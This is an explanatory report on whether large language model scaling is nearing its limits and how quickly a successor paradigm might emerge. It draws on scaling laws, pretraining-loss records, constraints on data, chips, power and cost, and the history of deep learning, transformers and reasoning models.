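# How quickly a new AI paradigm could follow the limits of large language model scaling

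## What would count as a limit to LLM scaling, and what as a new paradigm?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost all the intellectual work people can do. The closest systems in 2026 are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text and then go through further training. They can now also process images and sound and operate software. Their makers have improved them mostly by scaling, which means using more computing power ("compute") and data to train the models and more compute to run them. Many forecasts of AGI assume that scaling will keep working until AGI arrives. If it stops working earlier, researchers will need a different method, and the date of AGI will depend on how soon they find one, how fast chips, people and money move to it, and how long the new method takes to reach AGI.

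Much of the argument about the limits of LLM scaling and what comes next is confused because people use the same terms to mean different things. Someone who thinks LLMs are near their limit may mean that the supply of text is running out, that bigger models are no longer worth the money, or that no LLM will ever do some particular thing. "New paradigm" is even vaguer, and can mean anything from an extra training stage to abandoning neural networks.

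### How an LLM is made

A neural network passes data through layers of simple units. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights or parameters, determine the output. Most leading models use the transformer, a design introduced in 2017 that uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the most relevant parts of the input.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, which at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge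 but is awkward to use.

Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers train it on chosen examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and receives a reward for the good ones. The reward can come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. Training with automatic checks, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), has done much to produce today's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and so can use more compute on harder questions. Developers also build a harness around the finished model, using ordinary software to let it search, run code and act. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says roughly that pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the harness puts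 it to use.

After training, the weights stay fixed, so whatever a model picks up during a day's work is lost unless software stores it.

The *International AI Safety Report* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) goes further, describing the later training stages as starting to match and overtake pretraining in compute. Yet OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The two views are compatible, and together they suggest a working definition in which a new paradigm would have to replace LLM scaling as the main source of progress,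 so a new post-training technique that still relies on the same predictor would not count.

### What a scaling law measures

Developers track pretraining with a number called the loss. In Raschka's example, a model is given "I really like" and has to predict "chocolate". If it assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, its loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If the probability is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. The model's overall loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over every token in a text it has not trained on. A loss of zero would mean that the model predicted every token correctly and with certainty.

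A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many models. In its basic form it reads

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is compute, counted in floating-point operations. A common estimate of C, which *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses, is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. E is a floor. Researchers often identify it with the entropy of natural text, as *Fast and Simplex* (2025), a paper on a variant of attention, explains: a sentence that begins "I really like" can continue in many ways, and no predictor can know which. The rest of the formula, A·C^(−α), is the part of the loss that more compute can remove, and α sets how fast it goes.

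The removable part of the loss falls slowly as compute grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.054. Their formula had no floor, so the figures here use only its exponent. If the removable part of the loss is 1.00 today, ten times the compute brings it to 0.88, a hundred times to 0.78, and a thousand times to 0.69. Halving it takes about 375,000 times the compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, the halving would take a little over nine years. They also estimate that "effective compute", which multiplies together the gains from better chips, bigger budgets and more efficient algorithms, grows around tenfold a year. At that rate, the halving would take about five and a half years.

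By this arithmetic, improvement never stops, but each further step takes ten times the resources of the one before and yields a slightly smaller gain.

The formula also helps to classify improvements in method. *Fast and Simplex* cites studies which found that most proposed techniques shift the curve without changing the exponent. A technique that saves a constant fraction of compute offers the same proportional gain at every scale, whereas the gain from a higher exponent grows with the compute budget. If α were 0.060 instead of 0.054, a thousandfold increase in compute would bring the same improvement as a 2,150-fold increase at the lower exponent, and a millionfold increase the same as a 4.6-millionfold one. Small experiments can easily miss such a gain, which is one reason a promising successor might look unimpressive for a long time.

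The scaling law is a curve fitted to data, and its floor E is an estimate from the same fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the fit as local because the slope can differ from one regime to another. For example, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

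Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, recommends it as a research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A flat loss curve would therefore show a limit to pretraining, but not yet to LLM scaling, which also includes later training and the compute used when the model runs.

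### Three meanings of "limit"

The simplest kind of limit is a shortage of inputs, where C, or the data that has to grow with it, cannot be increased. Human-written text is the standard example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that language models will have used up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. Chips, electricity and sites for data centres could also run short. Developers have ways around a shortage of text, such as model-generated data, simulations, and reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own experience, but how far these can replace human text is an open question.

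Scaling could also reach a limit because of poor returns, when the inputs are available but the next tenfold increase would not earn back its cost. The scaling curve alone doesn't show where this limit lies, because it depends as much on what customers will pay as on α. Cheaper chips or a profitable new use for the models would push the limit outwards, and a fall in investment could bring it closer without any change in the science.

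Another possible limit is a missing ability, one that AGI needs and LLMs would not acquire at any scale. The formula has no term for this, because L measures only the average error in predicting text and could fall to E without the ability appearing. Genewein and colleagues list some candidates. Models may keep stating falsehoods because their training text doesn't label how uncertain each statement was. They may learn to act poorly from records of other people's actions, because those records lack the causal information a learner needs. Or they may be unable to form new concepts because they have only absorbed human ones. To illustrate this last concern, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on just as much text, but with the content restricted to science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would reason its way to general relativity.

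However, the same authors report that all of these problems have eased somewhat in newer models, and they do not know whether the easing will continue. They also mention the 2026 proof by OpenAI's agents that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, which is hard to reconcile with a low limit on reasoning. The proof is weaker evidence about whether models can form concepts, since people had already framed the question and developed the mathematics around it.

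Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish whether the current trajectory continues from whether it leads to the right destination. Shortages and poor returns bear on the first question, and a missing ability bears on the second. A method that learned from far less data would address a data shortage, and a cheaper method would address poor returns. Neither improvement would help with a missing ability, which would require a successor that could do something LLMs cannot. A missing ability is also the hardest of these limits to notice, since scores on existing tests could keep rising for years. Any of these limits would affect the date of AGI only if it held LLMs back before they reached AGI.

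### How far back would a successor branch off?

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates what "new paradigm" might mean by arranging the history of AI as an evolutionary tree. Neural networks (the 1950s) are the trunk, followed by multi-layer networks (1967), modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers (2010), the transformer and the LLM (2017), chatbots tuned with human feedback (2022), and reasoning at the time of use (2024). Today's chatbots share a very recent common ancestor with each other, but only a distant one with the other descendants of the multi-layer network. Alexander asks which common ancestor LLMs and AGI will share.

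The claim that "LLMs can't become AGI" therefore covers several positions. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and thinks it will probably use deep learning too. He describes two of the best-known sceptics. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks the first AGIs may well come from deep learning, but from a different branch of it than LLMs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts more of the current approach and expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

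Marcus's case shows a weakness in the tree comparison, since methods on separate branches can merge, unlike species. A hybrid would descend from two branches, as reasoning models already do, because reinforcement learning developed separately from language modelling. Distance on the tree also doesn't indicate how much of the existing equipment could be reused. A successor that branched off before the transformer might still run well on the chips the labs own, while a more closely related one might need different chips.

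Genewein and colleagues instead distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from true shifts. They see relatively broad agreement that the present recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI, although Sarma and colleagues treat the sufficiency of scaling as perhaps the central dispute in the field. Evolutions that may supply what is missing include much longer working memory, continual learning, and better training for agents that act in interactive environments. True shifts would be more drastic, such as completely new architectures or new procedures for optimising them, and Genewein and colleagues consider these close to impossible to predict. They classify a topic as an evolution partly by whether a large, active community already works on it with frontier models. This test makes sense for forecasting, because topics that many people work on tend to advance, but it gives little indication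 of how much of the current approach would survive.

Continual learning, which means learning that goes on while a system is in use, could be an evolution of today's paradigm or a successor to it, depending on the form it takes. In its weakest form, which already exists, developers repeatedly fine-tune released models and connect them to databases of recent facts. Genewein and colleagues note that some people also use the term for systems that store the products of their work and draw on them later, with no change to the weights. Both are evolutions because they leave the pretrained transformer in place. But the term also covers a system whose weights change through daily experience without new lessons wiping out old ones. Such a system would not have the frozen parameters that Genewein and colleagues include in their description of today's paradigm. If most of its skill came from what it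 learned after release, pretraining would no longer be the main source of progress, and it would be fair to call the system a successor. World models, which predict how an environment will change, are just as ambiguous. Genewein and colleagues count a shift to explicit world models as a possible change of paradigm and discuss robust internal ones as an evolution.

### Four intervals

If something other than LLM scaling produces AGI, the time until then has four parts: the wait until scaling reaches its limit, the search for a workable successor, the move of compute and people to that successor, and the progress from its first useful results to AGI. Adding these together can badly overstate the delay.

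An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that scaling would have produced AGI in 2033, but the limit binds in 2030. The search for a successor takes six years, the move to it one, and the climb to AGI four. If the search starts when the limit binds, AGI arrives in 2041, eight years late. If it starts in 2026, the successor is found in 2032 and AGI arrives in 2037, four years late. If it starts in 2022, the successor is found in 2028, before the limit binds, and AGI arrives in 2033 with no delay.

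Researchers are already searching for new paradigms, so some overlap with LLM scaling is safe to assume, though how much is harder to say. Genewein and colleagues, who write mainly about the period beyond AGI, expect work on scaling and on new paradigms to run in parallel during that period, with work on new paradigms perhaps intensifying if scaling hits a ceiling. Alexander thinks the labs already have proposals for new paradigms and would need a few months of confusion to try them out. But he also thinks they will not risk pursuing one while scaling LLMs still produces results. If he is right on both counts, the search before the limit consists of small trials that seldom get a frontier-sized budget, and six years of it may be worth much less than six years of searching by the whole industry. If the limit is a missing ability, the overlap would be even harder to judge, because a lab that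 has not noticed the limit has no reason to search harder.

Views on the total time vary widely. Alexander argues that a successor would most likely start where LLMs stopped and improve at the same rate, and puts the chance of an advance as big as the LLM or deep learning at one in four within three to five years. At the other extreme, sceptics think AGI needs a radical departure from current methods. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that such sceptics may put AGI in the 2050s or later, while advocates of more targeted innovations put it in the 2030s and 2040s, and those who trust in scaling put it in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Someone who is sure that LLMs will never be enough could agree with Alexander or with the sceptics. The two sides differ mostly on whether a lab already has the missing idea, and whether a system built on it would start from the level LLMs had reached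 or from well below it.

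## Is LLM scaling reaching its limits, and when could it?

LLMs were still improving quickly in late 2026. Pretraining, the stage that looked most stuck a year earlier, was improving faster than it had for years. But the best evidence comes from a few labs, and most of it concerns code and mathematics, where progress is easiest to make and measure.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 base models, which labs rarely share. Pachocki wrote in the accompanying post that OpenAI had weighed the help this would give competitors against the need for shared safety measures. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), while a model at about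 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect guessing among, which is 2.7 for a loss of 0.99 and 2.1 for a loss of 0.76.

Most of the fall in loss came at the end of the record. As thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. It began to drop again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the record, joined at February 2026. The first falls by 0.022 a year and the second by 0.156, giving their figure of a sevenfold speed-up. Getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, and takes one at the later rate. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up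 of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

These lines show loss against time, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company moved further along the old curve or found methods that shifted it. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that it did both in quick succession. gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. If so, part of the speed-up comes from catching up and will fade. Anthropic's losses give this explanation some support. They also seem to have fallen faster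 in 2026, but the change is less marked, partly because they had kept falling beforehand while OpenAI's were nearly flat.

The record also has weaknesses as a measurement. The sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which alone can alter the loss. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and has objected that newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that losses on code, web text and other material rose and fell closely together across 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download. That makes the emphasis on code a less likely explanation, although OpenAI's models may differ.

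Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of later training, so GPT-4o and o3 could have the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capabilities index, against o3's 149, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

Ivanov's study roughly estimates how much of the progress comes from these later stages. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of abilities rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The ratio is 52%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this ratio held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, progress would continue at about half its present speed after a complete halt in pretraining.

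### Have abilities sped up as well?

In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated on four measures. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Ivanov also used and which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Another was METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 50% of the time. The other two were an index of mathematics tests and WeirdML V2, a set of programming problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

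Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fits each curve to the early data, checks the curve's predictions for the following six months, then adds another data point and repeats the process. This guards against choosing a curve just because it fits the existing data well.

Progress on the first three measures had sped up. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. This may be because its conditions differ from those that developers train for, or because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

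Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It lists record scores of 147 for o3 in April 2025 and about 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. However, Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a second acceleration to match the sharp drop in OpenAI's loss. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long sequence of output tokens, and that the source of OpenAI's gains has shifted between this skill and pretraining over time.

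nostalgebraist makes a different comparison in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025, but neither lab has doubled its pace a second time. This looks to nostalgebraist like a single gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic achieved later. While reinforcement learning took up a small part of the training budget, developers could increase spending on it much faster than the total budget. Once it costs about as much as pretraining, as Google DeepMind's researchers say it is starting to, spending on it can grow only as fast as the total budget. The acceleration that began in 2024 could therefore end without LLMs reaching any limit, and progress would continue at a steady rate.

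### Text, chips, electricity and money

Text has the earliest estimated date of exhaustion of the four main inputs. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the stock of good public text at roughly 300 trillion tokens and forecast that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained its largest Llama 4 models, announced in 2025, on more than 30 trillion tokens. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers divide it evenly between bigger models and more text, the amount of text doubles each year and reaches 300 trillion tokens in 2028. Past datasets grew faster, by almost fourfold a year according to Epoch AI's count, and at that rate they would reach 300 trillion tokens in early 2027.

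A shortage should therefore be close, yet OpenAI's loss has been falling faster. This is weak evidence against a data wall, because OpenAI measured the loss on code, and developers can generate more code and run it to see whether it works. They can't test ordinary prose this way, but they can reuse it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. Reuse would delay the shortage by two years if the need for text doubles annually, and by about one year if it quadruples.

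The supply of chips has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2024, while the computing power used in the largest runs grew about fourfold a year. If the largest run used 3% of the chips, the largest run a little over six years later would need all of them at those rates. Developers can get more from the same chips by training for longer or using less precise arithmetic. They can also divert chips from serving customers, but they would lose revenue. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) expected the main bottlenecks to be high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor, but still projected enough chips for a run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030.

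They expected electricity to be a tighter limit, allowing a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The power used by the largest training runs had been doubling every year. On that trend, the largest run in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts, more than the 1 to 5 gigawatts they expected a single site to offer. The developer would have to either build its own power plants or spread the run over several sites with fast connections between them.

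Some current models were trained with far less compute than these ceilings allow. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often well under, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Three years of fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would have led to more than 10²⁷, so these Claude models were among the leading models with less than a tenth of the compute the trend implies. A lab that started at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and quadrupled its training compute every year would reach about 2.6 × 10²⁸ in 2030, an eighth of what Sevilla and colleagues thought the power supply would allow. The real margin is smaller because experiments and customers also need the lab's chips, but neither chips nor electricity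 looks likely to stop such a lab's training runs from growing this decade.

Rising costs could slow scaling sooner. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. That growth cannot last. If total spending on AI data centres were a round $500 billion in 2026 and grew at the same rate, it would reach $16.6 trillion in 2030, more than half the annual output of the United States. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued on similar grounds that the 2020s are an unusual period, because investment in AI can rise only once from very little to a noticeable share of the economy's output.

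After that, budgets can grow only about as fast as the economy, and most further growth in compute has to come from cheaper chips. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys improves by about 30% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute takes almost nine years, compared with 20 months when compute grows fourfold a year.

Better methods would partly offset the slowdown. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, collects three estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given performance to halve: 8, 6 and 7.5 months. The last estimate is equivalent to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, this means effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or tenfold every 11 months. If compute grew by only 30% a year, effective compute would grow 3.9-fold a year and take 20 months to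 grow tenfold. So when spending levels off around 2030, progress would continue at a little over half its former speed, provided that better methods keep arriving. They may not, because researchers need compute to find and test them. However, budgets could keep growing for longer if AI earned enough to enlarge the economy noticeably.

### Abilities that scale might never bring

Critics of LLMs mostly accept that scaling will keep improving performance, but argue that the models will still lack important human abilities. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, attributes LLMs' abilities largely to imitation of human text. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that human learning must involve more than imitation, because people invented language, science and industry with no earlier text to copy. On this view, LLMs can recombine what people have worked out and go a little beyond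 it, but can't keep building on their own discoveries.

RLVR is the obvious answer to Byrnes, because it rewards any solution that passes the check, even one unlike anything a person has written. It is less clear how far RLVR takes a model beyond its pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the base models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with RLVR. RLVR seemed mainly to increase how often models produced solutions that the base models could already find. But the models in that study were small by the standards of 2026, and it is hard to explain the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations as something a base model could have produced by luck. Byrnes's point about accumulation holds up better, because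 an LLM's weights stay fixed while it works.

Yann LeCun objects that predicting words does not give a system a model of the physical world that it can use to predict the results of its actions. He often compares an LLM with a four-year-old, who has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large LLM. He also argues that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. If every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000.

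The results of 2026 count heavily against the calculation. Reasoning models write very long answers and still reach correct proofs because they can go back and fix mistakes, which the formula assumes they can't do. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use with tasks that take about 40 minutes each, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The claim about the physical world has faced a much milder test, since proofs, programs and office software don't involve handling objects. LeCun could be right about robots but wrong about AGI if AGI means doing almost all intellectual work.

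Gary Marcus has argued since long before LLMs that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data. In an experiment he describes in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he trained a small network to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it failed to copy the final 1, though a person would have seen the rule at once. Marcus expects larger networks to fail in the same way whenever a problem is far enough from their training data.

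ARC-AGI-3 is a fair test of Marcus's claim that LLMs fail at novelty in general, because a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The claim is no longer defensible in that form. A weaker version is that LLMs improve more slowly on tasks unlike those their developers train for. Results on WeirdML V2 fit that version, with steady progress but no acceleration, though it is only one test with a short history.

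In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones, though they do not argue for a permanent ceiling. RLVR is likely to produce such a gap because it needs an automatic check. Software can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether a research question is worth ten years of work. Developers can train on human ratings instead, but these are expensive and people are easily impressed by the wrong things.

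The best results of 2026 do little to answer this argument, because nearly all of them are in checkable work. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that accelerated in its own study are also concentrated in programming and mathematics. If skill in checkable work carries over to judgement, the gap should eventually narrow without any new method. There is little evidence of such carryover so far, and since AGI would also have to do open-ended work, this is the most serious of the four doubts.

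### What would show that a limit had been reached?

A pause in progress can easily be mistaken for a limit. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years, which at the end of 2025 could have been taken as evidence that pretraining was finished, but the loss fell sharply a few months later. One lab's results are therefore not enough to establish a limit, and neither is a loss chart that doesn't show compute. With the exponent from Kaplan's 2020 scaling law, ten times the compute should remove about 12% of the reducible loss. If several labs each used ten times as much compute and got a clearly smaller reduction, on prose as well as code, pretraining would have reached a limit.

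For LLM scaling as a whole, the rate at which the best scores rise is a better indicator. Epoch AI puts the trend in its index at 16.6 points a year. If Ivanov's ratio applies to the leading labs, the rate would be expected to fall to eight or nine points if pretraining stopped producing gains but the later stages continued to. A fall to nearly zero at several labs, with spending still rising, would mean that the later stages had also stopped producing gains. If the labs had cut spending first, the limit would be financial. This measure also requires tests hard enough for the best models to keep improving their scores, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities are becoming harder to measure.

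The sign of a missing ability would be that models stay bad at one kind of work, probably open-ended, despite a tenfold increase in compute and a serious attempt to train them for it, while their scores on everything else keep going up.

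## How long did earlier changes of paradigm take, and can they date the next one?

Deep learning, the transformer and reasoning models are three recent, well-documented changes in the main method of AI research. For each, the table shows when researchers published the main idea, when it first clearly beat the alternatives, and when most leading labs had adopted it. The compute figures are estimates by Epoch AI.

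| Method | Main idea published | First clear advantage | Use by most leading labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 1989 | September 2012 (AlexNet, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP) | About 2014 |
| Transformer | June 2017 (7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP) | May 2020 (GPT-3, 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) | About 2022 |
| Reasoning models | 2022 | September 2024 (o1, compute unknown) | Early 2025 |

The time between a new idea and its first advantage over existing methods fell from 23 years to about three, and then to a little under three. These waits had different causes, some of which are unlikely to recur, so the trend is weak evidence that a successor will come quickly.

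### Deep learning

Most of the components of deep learning were already years old by 1989. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) traces backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Japanese researchers described a deep convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image, in 1982. LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989, but neural networks remained marginal in AI research for two more decades.

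The main reason was hardware. Training a network takes huge numbers of multiplications that can run side by side, but processors then were slow and worked through instructions mostly in sequence. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every 21 months until 2010, roughly in line with the improvement of chips. At that rate, a computer in 1989 had about one eight-thousandth of the power of a comparable one in 2012. AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning famous, trained for five or six days in 2012, and the same run would have taken about 120 years in 1989.

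Even that figure leaves out the switch to graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed for video games. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) puts the speed-up from GPUs at 50-fold or more, worth about ten years of progress at the old rate. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same job with two cores and four GPUs.

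Labelled data was also scarce. In a prologue later added to their AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation than were available in the 1980s. ImageNet, the collection they used, had over 15 million labelled images, compared with tens of thousands in earlier collections.

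Doubt about neural networks also contributed to the delay. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that shallow networks could not handle complex tasks, which, according to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), convinced two generations of researchers to avoid all neural networks. As late as 2012, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used them. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), ImageNet's annual contest had no deep learning entries in 2010 or 2011 and only one in 2012. That entry, AlexNet, won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), written by the contest's organisers, calls 2012 a turning point. Most entrants used deep networks the following year, and nearly all did by 2014. By then Google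 and Microsoft were also training deep networks.

So the doubt lasted for decades, then ended about two years after a decisive result. It probably made the wait for hardware longer, since few people would pay for a large experiment they expected to fail. But belief could have saved only part of that wait. At one doubling every 21 months, a hundred times the usual budget puts a project at most 12 years ahead of everyone else, which still leaves at least 11 of the 23 years. Discovery also took some of the time, though it accounts for the smallest share. AlexNet relied on a simpler type of artificial neuron that trained several times faster, and on dropout, a new technique that switches off random units during training so that the network can't simply memorise its examples.

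### The transformer

The transformer met much less resistance. Google's researchers built it for translation, where it was better than existing systems from the start. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites a finding that the transformer matched a leading 2014 system with 61 times less compute. Researchers took longer to find out that a transformer trained only to predict text could do many other things.

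Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, attributes the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT mostly to scaling up. The compute record supports this only in part, because much of the capacity already existed. OpenAI trained GPT-1 in 2018 with 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, GPT-2 in 2019 with 1.9 × 10²¹ and GPT-3 in 2020 with 3.1 × 10²³. GPT-3 used about 42,000 times as much compute as the first transformer, from 2017. But in September 2016, nine months before the transformer appeared, Google had already used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP on a translation system of an older design, more than three times as much as GPT-2 used. In late 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, used about a third as much compute as GPT-3, and OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 used about a fifth.

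The labs could therefore have trained GPT-2 in 2017, and a model not far short of GPT-3 in 2019, if they had known it was worth doing. They were mostly waiting for evidence about what to scale.

Scale also explains little of the two and a half years from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. InstructGPT, which OpenAI tuned with human ratings in January 2022, used barely more total compute than GPT-3. The difference was the post-training, and OpenAI still had to decide to turn the result into a product, which it did that November. GPT-4, released in March 2023, did need new computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 68 times as much compute as GPT-3's.

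Other labs took 15 months to release a language model that exceeded GPT-3's compute, according to Epoch AI's records. The Israeli company AI21 Labs was first, and Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Baidu and Meta had all done so by May 2022.

### Reasoning models

In 2022 researchers at Google showed that LLMs solved more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to do this through reinforcement learning. The Chinese lab DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, a comparable model whose weights and method it published. By the end of February, Google, Anthropic and xAI had reasoning models too.

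Most of this time went into finding a training procedure that made long chains of reasoning reliable. Scaling up took little of it. Epoch AI thinks o1 probably started from a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which it estimates was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI already had such a model and needed to add a training stage to it. There was also little doubt to overcome, because the step-by-step prompts had worked immediately.

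Rivals could copy reasoning models within months because these models kept the transformer and its pretraining. For the same reason, they are an addition to LLM scaling rather than a successor. Their timing is a fair guide for new methods that can be added to an existing model, but a much weaker one for methods that require training a model from scratch.

### Methods that did not take over

All three cases are successes, so they can't show how often a promising method fails. Symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge and rules for a computer to apply, was the mainstream from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. Hooker describes how governments and companies built machines around its programming languages. Hooker's examples include Japan's fifth-generation computer project and the American Connection Machine, whose maker went bankrupt after its military research funding ran out.

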